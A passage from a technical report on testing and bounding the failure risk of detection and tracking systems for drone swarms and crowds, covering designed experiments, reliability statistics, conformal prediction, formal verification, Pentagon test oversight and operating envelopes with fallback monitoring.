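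The similarity curve falls gradually, while the other three fall sharply. The spacing curve drops between 20 and 10 metres, which suggests that the sensor or detector can no longer separate neighbouring objects. The number curve drops between 100 and 200 drones. The bird curve drops between 50 and 100 birds, as the total number of objects rises from 100 to 150. The last two drops could both come from a single limit of about 120 tracks. A system with that limit could follow at most 60% of 200 objects, 80% of 150 and 48% of 250, and the measured shares are slightly below those figures.

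The engineers can then locate each drop more precisely. They test the system with 150 drones, and if it fails, they test it with 125. Each test halves the remaining range, so four tests narrow a gap of 100 drones to about six.

Changing one factor at a time does not show how factors combine. Suppose the engineers also test identical drones at close spacing:

| Spacing | Varied drones | Identical drones |
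|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 97% | 90% |
| 10 m | 71% | 35% |

Making the drones look identical lowers the tracker's score by 7 percentage points when they are far apart but by 36 when they are close together, because the tracker needs appearance to tell nearby drones apart. Statisticians call this an interaction. Adding the separate losses from identical appearance and close spacing would predict a score of 64% for identical drones 10 metres apart, nearly twice the actual figure.

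### Designed experiments

A designed experiment uses a small, carefully chosen set of combinations to estimate the effect of each factor and the main interactions. This works if a few factors and pairs of factors cause most of the variation, which is often but not always true.

Cheney and King began with eight factors, including the drone's speed, the accuracy of its sensor and the numbers of real and false targets. Testing every combination of high and low settings would have taken 2^8 = 256 runs. They used a Plackett–Burman design, which can screen up to 11 factors in 12 runs by changing many factors at once in a balanced pattern. This design gives only a rough estimate of each effect, but it showed that speed dominated the results. At 15 metres per second, the drone used so much fuel that it covered little of its area. They lowered the top speed to 10 metres per second so that the effects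 of the other factors would be visible.

Cheney and King then fixed the altitude and the camera's field of view, which left six factors and 64 combinations of high and low settings. These runs revealed interactions between factors and curved relationships. Two settings per factor cannot describe a curve, so they added cases with middle settings. The final design had 80 runs, whereas testing every combination of three settings per factor would have taken 729. They ran the design twice for each way of organising the search, to estimate how much results varied by chance.

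Analysts can fit an equation, called a response surface, to such results and use it to predict performance at settings nobody tested. The equation is reliable only within the range of the test. Cheney and King's densest case had 38 objects in 292,500 square metres, or one per square about 88 metres on a side, so their results cannot be used to predict what happens when drones fly 10 metres apart.

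Fitting a smooth curve to test results can also make a sudden drop look gradual. If the engineers in the earlier example had tested only 5, 100 and 200 drones and fitted a quadratic curve to the results, the curve would predict a success rate of 101% for 50 drones. For 120 drones it would predict 91%, although a system with room for 120 tracks might still follow 96%. Designed experiments are good for finding which factors matter, but engineers need closely spaced tests to find where performance collapses.

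An earlier thesis, *Cooperative Behavior Schemes* (Gillen, 2001), used designed experiments to study whether autonomous munitions that search a wide area for targets would be more effective if they cooperated. In its simulations, cooperation could not compensate for a higher rate of attacks on false targets. The best settings for the cooperation rule were very sensitive to every characteristic of the battlefield, so settings that worked well in one scenario could work badly in another.

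Gillen also pointed out that an earlier study by the research organisation RAND simulated a battlefield with large clusters of targets but no civilian vehicles or other non-targets, so the weapons had nothing to attack by mistake. A test that varies only the number of real targets has the same flaw, because it can't measure false alarms caused by harmless objects.

### Searching for failures

Failures may depend on rare combinations that a fixed plan misses. Suppose 30 of the 15,625 cases make a system fail. If engineers test 300 cases at random, they have a 44% chance of finding at least one.

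In an adaptive search, a program uses the results so far to choose the next test case. It might begin with 50 varied cases, then make small changes to those in which the system came closest to failing. It needs a score to measure this, such as the time left before a deadline or the difference between the best and second-best assignments in the tracker, because a pass or fail result wouldn't show which cases were close. The program must also try some very different cases, or it may keep finding versions of one failure and miss others.

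Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied this method to a prototype that warns pilots about other aircraft. Their program searched for the most likely sequences of events that would end in a near-collision, and it did so significantly better than random simulation. They reported results for encounters with one other aircraft and with several.

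An adaptive search chooses hard cases, so the share that fail doesn't show how often the system would fail in real use. If 40 of 300 cases fail, the system might still fail in far fewer than 13% of real situations. Some failures may also come from the simulator. For example, a search may find that a tracker fails when two drones occupy the same point, which real drones cannot do. Engineers therefore have to restrict the search to physically possible scenes and repeat the most important failures with real hardware.

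### Measuring each stage and the whole chain

Testing each stage separately does not show how well they work together. If a detector, a tracker and a classifier each succeed on 95% of objects, the chain would succeed on about 86% if errors were independent. The true figure could be higher if all three tend to fail on the same hard objects. It could also be lower, because engineers often test a tracker on clean detections, but in use it receives detections with gaps and false alarms.

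A test of the whole chain shows that objects went missing but not at which stage. Missed detections and false alarms can also offset each other in the totals.

Engineers can find which stage causes the losses by replacing one stage's output with the correct answer, as He, Yu and Wong did with the boxes in their stadium study. Suppose the whole chain loses 40 of 200 drones. With perfect detections it loses 12, and with perfect tracks as well it loses 2. The detector accounts for 28 of the losses, the tracker for 10 and identification for 2. This split is approximate, because a better tracker might have made up for some of the detector's misses.

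This requires access to data from inside the system, which manufacturers may treat as proprietary. Porter and colleagues report that the manufacturers of several systems had already done so. They recommend that the military obtain rights to the decision-making software and its data, and that systems record data about themselves for testers to use.

An average over test scenes can hide a collapse in the most crowded ones. Suppose a test set has 100 scenes:

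| Objects per scene | Number of scenes | Objects tracked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 98% |
| 50 | 9 | 95% |
| 200 | 1 | 40% |

The average over scenes is 97%. It falls to 86% if every object counts equally, because the single dense scene contains 200 of the 1,100 objects. Neither average shows that the system loses most objects in a crowd of 200. Testers should report results separately for each density and state how many scenes each figure is based on. The 40% result for 200 objects comes from a single scene, so they would need more scenes of that density before relying on it.

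### Results from live multi-drone trials

Public reports of live trials mostly describe whether drones could fly together or whether a defence could stop them. They rarely give the number of drones each stage of the defence detected and tracked.

In October 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Pentagon reported that the drones made collective decisions and adapted their formation. In a 2021 exercise for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to Raytheon, which developed the control software. Simulated drones let testers raise the numbers cheaply, but a camera or radar on the range cannot detect them. The British Army used only eight drones in its experiments, but ran them for eight weeks, which gave it far more time to repeat tests.

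Other trials tested defences. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in April 2025 that soldiers had used an experimental radio-wave weapon to defeat two swarms in a single engagement, and that the weapon had stopped more than 100 drones across all its trials. In August 2025, the American manufacturer Epirus reported that its Leonidas microwave weapon had disabled all 61 drones flown against it at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, including 49 at once.

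The 49-drone result is better evidence about the weapon than about detection and tracking. A microwave beam can disable several drones at once, so the defence may not need a separate, correct track for each. Because the drones all faced the same weapon at the same moment, the result is closer to one observation of a dense attack than to 49 independent successes. Epirus was reporting on its own product, and the totals don't show how performance would change if the drones were spaced differently or birds were in view.

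### The gap between simulation and reality

Because live trials with hundreds of objects are rare, most evidence about such numbers has to come from simulation. Engineers check a simulation by recreating a live trial in it, with the same number of objects, positions and weather, and comparing the results. Suppose they do this for three group sizes:

| Drones | Simulation | Live trial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
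| 5 | 97% | 93% | 4 points |
| 10 | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| 20 | 95% | 84% | 11 points |

The widening gap suggests that the simulation leaves out a problem that gets worse as more drones fly, such as radio interference between them. Subtracting a fixed 11 points from its prediction for 200 drones would probably still leave the estimate too optimistic.

The size of the gap is uncertain. If each live figure comes from 100 observed drones, the margin of error is about 5 points for the smallest group and 7 for the largest. Chance could therefore explain the gap for the smallest group but is unlikely to explain the gap for the largest. Drones in the same flight share weather and equipment, so the real margins are wider.

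Engineers should also compare intermediate results, such as the number of detections, position errors and processing time, between simulated and real tests. A simulation that makes detection too easy and tracking too hard may predict the right final score for 20 drones because the two errors offset each other, but be badly wrong for 200.

Porter and colleagues point out that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. For these systems, they suggest fielding the least risky function first, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done if its riskier functions had been active. For example, a drone defence could track real air traffic with its weapons disconnected and log which objects it would have engaged. These logs would give testers real sensor data, but only for the numbers of objects that happen to appear.

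### US military testing in 2026

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has repeatedly reported that it cannot recreate realistic numbers of threats. In its review of test resources for the 2024 financial year, it wrote that testers were struggling to assess systems against surrogates that matched real threats in size, number and sophistication. No American range had enough transmitters and surrogates to imitate an advanced enemy's jamming, so testers could not produce "realistic signal density and congestion". That finding concerns radio signals, not the number of drones a range can fly, but a radar that works on a quiet range may perform worse when it has to pick out drones among many other signals.

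DOT&E's annual report of March 2026 says that to test shipboard lasers in the open air, the Navy will need approved surrogates for anti-ship missiles and for swarms of unmanned aircraft and boats. DOT&E also wants to expand a joint Navy and Air Force simulator for tests that the ranges cannot support, partly because of the density of threats. But it warns that rival countries are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated models of them. Only two validated threat models were available for recent tests of ships' electronic-warfare equipment.

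DOT&E continues to support designed experiments and statistical comparison of simulations with physical tests. It plans to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals, and to combine data from manufacturers, military testers and early use in the field. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also concluded that the Pentagon needed to update its policies to help modernise testing.

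The office has far fewer people to do this work. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered a reorganisation that he estimated would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) also cites GAO but gives a starting figure of 126, possibly because GAO's table leaves out some parts of the office. Both sources give 30 as the low point.

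The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that staff cuts were only one of several factors. DOT&E stopped overseeing one chemical detector, for example, because its development had stabilised. GAO also found that the remaining staff still had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. DOT&E wants more people with skills in software integration and data analysis to test systems that use AI, and plans to study where recent cuts have left gaps in expertise.

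Fast-moving programmes may be the most exposed. In the 2024 financial year, DOT&E received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of weapons that the Pentagon develops through a streamlined process, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO has since asked whether Congress needs to require such oversight explicitly, and whether the Pentagon should have its own store of digital test data instead of relying on one that a contractor manages. Without old test data, engineers cannot check a new simulation against earlier live trials.

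By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon had also withdrawn the office's public weapons-testing reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Outsiders will find it harder to learn how many objects a system faced in its tests, or whether the testers had enough surrogates to make those tests realistic.

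## How far test results can bound the risk of failure

A test shows how often a system failed during the test. To say anything about later use, engineers need a bound, which is a claim that the failure rate is below some figure, with a stated confidence and under stated conditions. An example is "the system misses fewer than 1% of drones, with 95% confidence, in groups of up to 50 drones that fly at least 20 metres apart in clear weather".

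A test result can bound the risk of failure only for the conditions that the test sampled. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a car that must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. Testers run the software on 100,000 images of stop signs and accept it if it misses fewer than 149. The result is valid only if the images are a representative sample of those streets, and it supports no claim about streets elsewhere. Similarly, a test on images of nearly empty station platforms supports no claim about full ones.

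### How many tests a claim needs

If a system fails on a share p of objects and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, the chance of 299 passes in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A system that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore rarely pass all 299 tests, so engineers who see 299 passes and no failures can claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence.

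Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The number of tests grows tenfold with each additional nine:

| Reliability claimed | Tests without a failure, 95% confidence | Tests without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 95% describes the test procedure. If a system's failure rate is 1% or more, the procedure would approve it at most one time in 20. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%.

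For very rare failures, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers cause at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. It argues that the tolerable rate for a self-driving car's perception software is at least 20 times lower. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 15 billion kilometres of driving without a fatality.

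A good system can also be rejected. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. Engineers can allow some failures if they run more tests. Allowing one failure raises the number needed from 299 to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends choosing the number of tests so that a system with about half the permitted failure rate is likely to pass. With 2,000 tests and up to 12 failures allowed, such a system would have about a 79% chance of passing, and one with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 4% chance.

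Engineers can run fewer tests by searching for hard cases, provided that they correct for oversampling those cases. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes how to weight such samples. If a simulation draws dense scenes ten times as often as they occur in use, each failure in a dense scene counts as a tenth of a failure. To calculate these weights, engineers need to know how often dense scenes occur in use.

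Evidence from before the tests can also reduce the number of tests needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines test results with an initial degree of confidence, which might come from the record of similar systems, and makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that confidence. Suppose engineers are initially 90% confident that a system practically never fails. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability is on a failure rate just above 1%. After 75 tests without a failure, they could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, which is 224 fewer tests than they would need without the initial confidence. But 90% initial confidence would be hard to justify for a learned detector in a crowd. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that nobody can expect self-driving software to be free of faults,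 because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

### Why a crowd is not thousands of tests

Test results for 50 people in one image contain less information than 50 results from separate scenes, because errors within a scene tend to occur together.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, between the errors on two objects in the same scene. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the system always gets either every object in a scene right or every object wrong. If each error has variance v, the variance of the number of errors among m objects is mv when they are independent. With correlation, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρv, which gives mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Dividing the number of objects by the same factor gives the number of independent tests they are worth:

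effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of objects and m is the number in each scene. For 100 scenes of 50 objects and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 5,000 objects count as about 463. The table shows how the bound depends on ρ if the system makes no errors in those 100 scenes.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
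|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 1,449 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 463 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Adding objects to a scene soon yields little extra evidence, because a scene can never count as more than 1/ρ independent tests, which is five when ρ is 0.2. A scene of 200 objects counts as 4.9 tests, so supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes 61 such scenes. Supporting a claim of 99.99% takes more than 6,100, which no test range could stage with real drones.

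The correction is approximate, and the value of ρ is its least reliable part. Engineers estimate ρ from how errors cluster, so they cannot estimate it from a test without errors. A value estimated from sparse scenes may be too low for dense ones, where objects hide one another. Scenes filmed on the same day at the same site are also correlated, so even the number of scenes overstates the amount of independent evidence.

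Counting whole scenes is safer than counting individual drones. Suppose a drone defence must have at least a 95% chance of detecting all 200 drones in an attack. If it detects every drone in 59 independent scenes of 200, engineers can claim this with 95% confidence. A claim based on individual drones would need a failure rate below about 1 in 3,900, which takes about 11,700 independent tests without a failure to show. The 59 scenes contain almost the same number of drones (11,800), but the scene-based claim holds even if detections within a scene are correlated.

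### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a detector's output without changing the detector. Suppose engineers have 19 images, each with one drone whose position they know. For each image, they measure how many pixels they need to add to every side of the detector's box to contain the whole drone. They take the 18th smallest of the 19 values, say 12 pixels. From then on, the system enlarges every box by 12 pixels on each side.

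If the next image comes from the same source as the first 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18/20 chance of falling in the first 18, so the enlarged box contains the drone at least 90% of the time. This holds for any detector, but a less accurate one needs a larger margin.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply the idea to three settings of a detector: the confidence a box needs before the system reports it, the margin around it and the number of possible classes listed for it. To set the confidence threshold, they used 2,500 images from COCO, a public set of everyday photographs, and aimed for at most 2% of images with fewer boxes than real objects. The rule is:

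(calibration images with too few boxes + 1) ÷ (2,500 + 1) ≤ 0.02

The 1 is added to cover the worst case for the next image. The rule permits 49 images with too few boxes. On 2,500 other images, the detector DETR returned too few boxes for 1.9%, which was within the limit, but it kept an average of 26.4 boxes per image. A milder rule, which limits the average share of missing boxes, required an average of 18.9 boxes per image.

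The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a detector can meet it by reporting many boxes that contain nothing. This particular rule also only counts boxes, so two boxes on one person can make up for none on another. Adding margins around the boxes can cover each object with its own box only if at least as many boxes survive non-maximum suppression as there are objects. In the earlier row of 200 people, suppression left at most 100 boxes, and no threshold or margin could restore the others.

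Andéol and colleagues also stress that the guarantee is an average over images, so losses can be heavy in a few crowded images even when it holds. Engineers could calibrate each density separately, but a 2% limit would then require at least 49 calibration scenes at every density, even if none of them contained an error.

A guarantee that covers several predictions at once needs a stricter error limit on each. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the permitted error by four to cover all four edges of a box, so a 10% limit for the box becomes 2.5% per edge. Applying the same 10% limit to a whole scene of 200 boxes would leave 0.0125% per edge, and calibration would need at least 7,999 examples. The margins would probably be very wide.

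*Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that produces a set of possible boxes for each object and a set of possible links between one image and the next. Each set contains the true answer with high probability, which tests on COCO and MOT17 confirmed. In the earlier example of three people behind a tram, such a tracker could report that person A is now at either 4.2 or 5.2 metres, instead of choosing the wrong one. In a dense crowd, the set might include ten people, which would be correct but of little use to an officer who has to stop one of them.

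Objects in the same scene cause the same difficulty here as in counting tests. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains that the ranking argument fails when calibration data contain several observations from one group and the next observation comes from a new group. *Conformal Prediction* (2024), an overview, describes three remedies. One averages the groups' error distributions, but its guarantee is only approximate unless there is a lot of data. Another calibrates within each group and then across groups, which is valid for small samples but tends to make the margins too wide. The simplest uses one random observation from each group, so 100 scenes of 50 people would give 100 data points and leave 4,900 observations unused. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) avoids the problem for robots that move around obstacles by treating each whole environment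 as one calibration example.

### What happens when density rises

The ranking argument assumes that future scenes resemble the calibration scenes. If 10% of calibration scenes are crowded, and the detector misses 20% of objects in those and 1% in the others, the average miss rate per scene is 2.9%. If 80% of scenes are crowded during a festival, the average rises to 16.2%, even though the detector's miss rate for each kind of scene is unchanged.

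*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports such a loss in robots that predict where pedestrians will walk. The predicted regions were supposed to miss a pedestrian's true position at most 10% of the time, but they temporarily missed more often in unfamiliar scenes. The robots also trimmed the regions to leave themselves room to move, which voids the guarantee even in familiar scenes. Regions that adapted to the direction of recent errors generally did better than circles.

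One way to correct for changed conditions is to give more weight to the calibration scenes that resemble the new ones. The mix of scenes may change, but this method requires correct weights and a detector that makes the same errors in a given kind of scene as before (summarised in *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression*, 2026). In the festival example, each crowded scene would get a weight of 8 and each of the rest about 0.22. Weighting cannot correct for scenes with 200 people if the calibration set contains none.

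Other repairs need less knowledge of the new mix but have their own costs:

- *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested images from 26 domains in changing proportions. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below its target for some mixes, while three new methods stayed above it. Calibrating for the worst domain also worked, but gave much larger prediction sets than most images needed.
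- Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on new images that nobody has labelled, using the classifier's own answers as labels. This reduced the loss of coverage on small images of digits and objects, at the price of larger sets. A detector that misses people in a crowd would supply labels with the same people missing.
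- *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) recalibrates when errors over a block of time become too frequent. The system must learn the true answer soon after each prediction, which is possible for a pedestrian's next step but rarely for a drone that nobody detected.

### What formal verification can prove

Testing checks a sample of inputs, but formal verification proves a property for every input in a defined set. Most tools do this by calculating ranges. If a pixel's brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network computes 2x − 1, the result must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The tool carries such ranges through every layer. If the final range is too wide to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the inputs into smaller sets and repeats the calculation for each. The number of splits can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

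Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled each of the 186 problems on a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions within about two minutes. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each network takes five numbers as input and has 300 neurons.

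The competition also includes an object detector, a cut-down version of YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A common detector input of 640 by 640 has about 150 times as many pixels. The property to prove is that at least one box still finds a given object after any small change to the pixels. This property covers only one object and the network's raw output, before suppression. A detector could satisfy it and still miss every other object in the image, or discard the box during suppression.

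What a tool can prove depends on more than the size of the network. The competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, on problems that range from changing one pixel to changing all of them. In a separate trial with much smaller networks and images, the winning tool ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, despite having 1,000 seconds for each. Verifiers also contain errors. Of the 13 tools, 8 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope that competitions will eventually require proofs that others can check.

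Verifying full-size detectors is still largely impractical. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar detection, called verification of detectors such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources. It instead tested the detectors on deliberately altered images, which can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. *VerifIoU* (2024) calculated guaranteed limits on how far the box around a runway could shift after small changes to an image. It handled only one box and left suppression and YOLO detectors to future work.

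A second problem, which faster tools would not solve, is defining the property to be proved. "Every image within 1% of this one" is a precise set, but nobody has a mathematical definition of every possible image of 200 people in a square. Trackers pose a similar difficulty. The Hungarian algorithm provably finds the best-scoring set of pairings, but this does not guarantee that the identities are correct, and in the tram example they were wrong.

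### Guarantees that come from the design

Engineers can guarantee limits on workload much more easily, because they choose those limits themselves. If an admission cap allows at most 100 tracks and 100 detections into the matching stage, there are at most 10,000 pairings to score. If scoring each pairing takes at most 0.5 microseconds and finding the best assignment takes at most 8 ms, matching finishes within 13 ms, however many objects are in the scene.

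This guarantee needs no representative sample of scenes, so it does not weaken when density rises. It depends on true worst-case times for the hardware, including delays from other programs that share the processor. It covers only time, not whether the system processes everyone, and this cap would leave out at least half the people in a scene of 200.

Designers can make similar guarantees about memory and radar time. A radar limited to 50 tracks can update all of them on schedule, but the limit does not ensure that those 50 include the most dangerous objects. A system can therefore have a proven limit on its response time but only a statistical estimate of its accuracy.

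### Extrapolating beyond the tested density

Tests only cover scenes up to some density of objects. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (2026) tested a detector on 500 images in three density bands. It reports 99.5% accuracy for images with 10 to 20 people. The fullest image had 30 people, and the study leaves higher densities to future work. A site manager with 60 workers in view would have to decide whether the results still apply.

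One reason to extrapolate from test results is that test ranges cannot stage every large attack. Without extrapolation, operators would have no estimate for the situations they most fear. Another reason is that engineers understand some of the causes of failure well enough to calculate them. They can work out when a radar will run out of time or when neighbouring bounding boxes will overlap too much, then check the formula at the densities they can test.

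The case against is that data from low densities can fit very different predictions. Suppose a detector misses 1.0% of people in scenes of 10, 1.5% in scenes of 20 and 2.2% in scenes of 30. A straight line and an exponential curve both fit these invented results to within a tenth of a percentage point, but they soon diverge:

| Assumption | Misses with 60 people | Misses with 200 people |
|---|---|---|
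| Straight line | 4% | 12% |
| Exponential growth | 7% | All |
| Straight line, but only 100 prediction slots | 4% | At least 50% |

More tests with 10 to 30 people would help to choose between the first two assumptions but would not reveal the limit of 100 slots. A confidence bound covers only chance variation under the tested conditions, not uncertainty about which assumption is right. Adding tests under those conditions makes the bound narrower but no more relevant to a crowd of 200.

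The disagreement therefore depends on whether a new cause of failure appears between the tested and untested densities. Engineers can often tell from the design whether a fixed limit will cause one. They usually can't tell whether a learned detector will fail in a fuller scene, because nobody can read this from its parameters. They can at least test their extrapolation method by using tests with up to 50 people to predict the result for 100, then running that test. A correct prediction supports a cautious estimate for somewhat higher densities, but it does not establish a 95% bound for 200 people. A few dozen independent scenes at the density in question would be better evidence than thousands more at lower densities.

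### When an opponent chooses the conditions

Test results bound the average risk of failure over a mix of conditions. At a railway station, timetables, weather and people's habits determine that mix, and engineers can sample it. But an attacker can choose the number, spacing and timing of objects, and has reason to choose the conditions in which the defence performs worst.

Suppose scenes come in 100 equally common kinds, and a system handles 99 of them perfectly but always fails on the other. Its average failure rate is 1%, and a large random test would confirm this. But the system will fail every time if an opponent always produces the kind it can't handle. The bound from the test holds only for the mix of scenes tested. An opponent can shift the mix toward the failing kind without access to the software, by repeating whatever worked before.

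A bound that holds against such an opponent has to cover the worst condition instead of the average. Showing 99% reliability separately for each of the 100 kinds would take 29,900 tests without a failure. For the 15,625 combinations in the earlier test plan, it would take almost 4.7 million. Calibrating conformal prediction for the worst domain gives the same kind of protection, but it makes the prediction sets larger and covers only domains in the calibration data. An opponent can also look for conditions missing from both the tests and the calibration data.

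Workload limits and formal proofs remain valid even when an opponent chooses the inputs, because they hold for every input they cover. For example, an attacker who sends 500 drones cannot make a tracker with a properly set workload cap miss its deadline, though the tracker will leave most of the drones untracked.

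## How operating limits and fallbacks are set

A workload cap keeps a system on time when too many objects arrive, but engineers still have to decide what happens to the objects it leaves out, and they try to do this before deployment. They write an operating envelope, which states the conditions in which tests have shown the system works, and choose a fallback, which is what the system does outside those conditions.

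### From test results to an envelope

Suppose the engineers who tested the drone defence promise that it will track at least 90% of drones correctly from start to finish. In tests, it began to lose many objects at about 120 tracks, so a limit of 120 would leave no margin. If two new objects can appear every second and the system needs 10 seconds to switch to its fallback, 20 more may arrive during the switch. If its count can also be 10 too low, the limit should be 120 − 20 − 10 = 90.

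For spacing, performance dropped somewhere between 20 and 10 metres. The engineers start from the last good result, 20 metres, and add 5 metres for errors in measuring distance. Performance fell only gradually as more drones looked identical, so there the limit depends on how much loss they accept. A sample envelope might look like this:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Objects in view, including birds | 90 |
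| New objects | 2 per second |
| Spacing between drones | At least 25 metres |
| Identical drones | At most half |
| Birds | 50 |
| Types of object | Birds and the drone types used in the tests |
| Area | Within 3 km of the site, in airspace closed to other aircraft |
| Duration | Two hours, after which an operator must renew it |
| Weather and light | Clear daylight |

The system also has to meet the promised minimum when it is close to several limits at once. Suppose 40 drones fly 25 metres apart among 50 birds, and half of the drones look identical. In the earlier tests, close spacing alone lowered performance by about 2 percentage points, similarity by 3 and birds by 2. Subtracting these losses from the starting figure of 97% leaves 90%, which is exactly the promised minimum. However, close spacing and similarity together cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses, so the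 true figure is probably lower. The engineers would have to test this combination and tighten the limits if the system fell short.

A limit on where a system may operate is one of the easiest to enforce, because a system that knows its position can check it against a map without recognising any objects. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target while relying on a map that a person had drawn. A map can keep a drone out of a town, but it does not limit how many people or vehicles are inside the permitted area. A single successful strike is also weak evidence that the system is reliable.

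Time limits matter because an operator's check of an area goes out of date. If the operator confirms that nobody is within 1 km of a target zone, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could still reach it in 11 minutes, and a car at 20 metres per second in 50 seconds.

Results from one region may not apply in another. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives an example in an April 2026 proposal to Congress. Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, was first trained on images representing Afghanistan. It helped little when staff used it to follow refugees in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion, and its training data needed new satellite images of Ukraine.

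### How a system can notice that it has left its envelope

An envelope does not control what arrives, so the system has to notice when conditions exceed it. The obvious check is to count the objects in view, but a detector that misses objects also undercounts the crowd. In this invented example, the system should switch to its fallback when there are more than 90 people:

| People present | Share detected | Count reported |
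|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 48 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 150 | 56% | 84 |
| 200 | 40% | 80 |

The count never reaches 90, so the system never switches. Engineers cannot correct the count afterwards, because a report of 80 could mean 100 people or 200. Non-maximum suppression alone could cause this, as it did in the earlier row of 200 people.

The number of candidate boxes before suppression may be a better warning than the number of final detections. If each person produces about 20 boxes, 4,000 candidates suggest a crowd of 200, even if only 80 detections remain after suppression. This works only if the detector responds to most of the people. A station could also count people at its ticket gates, where they pass one at a time.

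Processing delay shows that computing time is running out, even when the object count is inaccurate. A cap on the number of detections admitted for processing hides this signal, so a system with a cap should record how many detections it discards.

Unstable tracks are another warning sign. If 50 drones cross the view in a minute and none leaves and returns, the tracker should start about 50 tracks. If it starts 150, it has probably lost each drone about twice and started a new track each time. The tracker can also record how often the second-best assignment scored almost as well as the best one. But tracks can look stable after an identity switch, as in the tram example.

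Disagreement between two sensors can help estimate how many objects both missed. Suppose a camera detects 60 drones and a radar detects 50, with 30 detected by both. The camera has found 30 of the radar's 50 drones, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all drones, there are 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 in total. Together the sensors have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80, so both have missed about 20. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

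The estimate assumes that the camera and radar miss drones independently. If both tend to miss the same small or hidden drones, the true number is higher. The system also has to match the camera's detections with the radar's, which becomes harder as the drones get closer together.

A sensitive monitor will sometimes trigger the fallback by mistake. If it checks conditions once a second and is wrong in one check out of 10,000, it will interrupt the system about nine times a day. The system could also switch back and forth between normal operation and the fallback if the object count hovers around the limit. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, for example by entering the fallback above 90 objects and leaving it only after the count has stayed below 75 for 30 seconds.

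None of these signals is certain to show when a learned detector is seeing something unlike its training images. ARI argues that such a detector can be confident and wrong, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably notice this in real time. Even crude limits on area, time and weather are therefore valuable, because the system can check them without the detector.

### What the fallbacks cost

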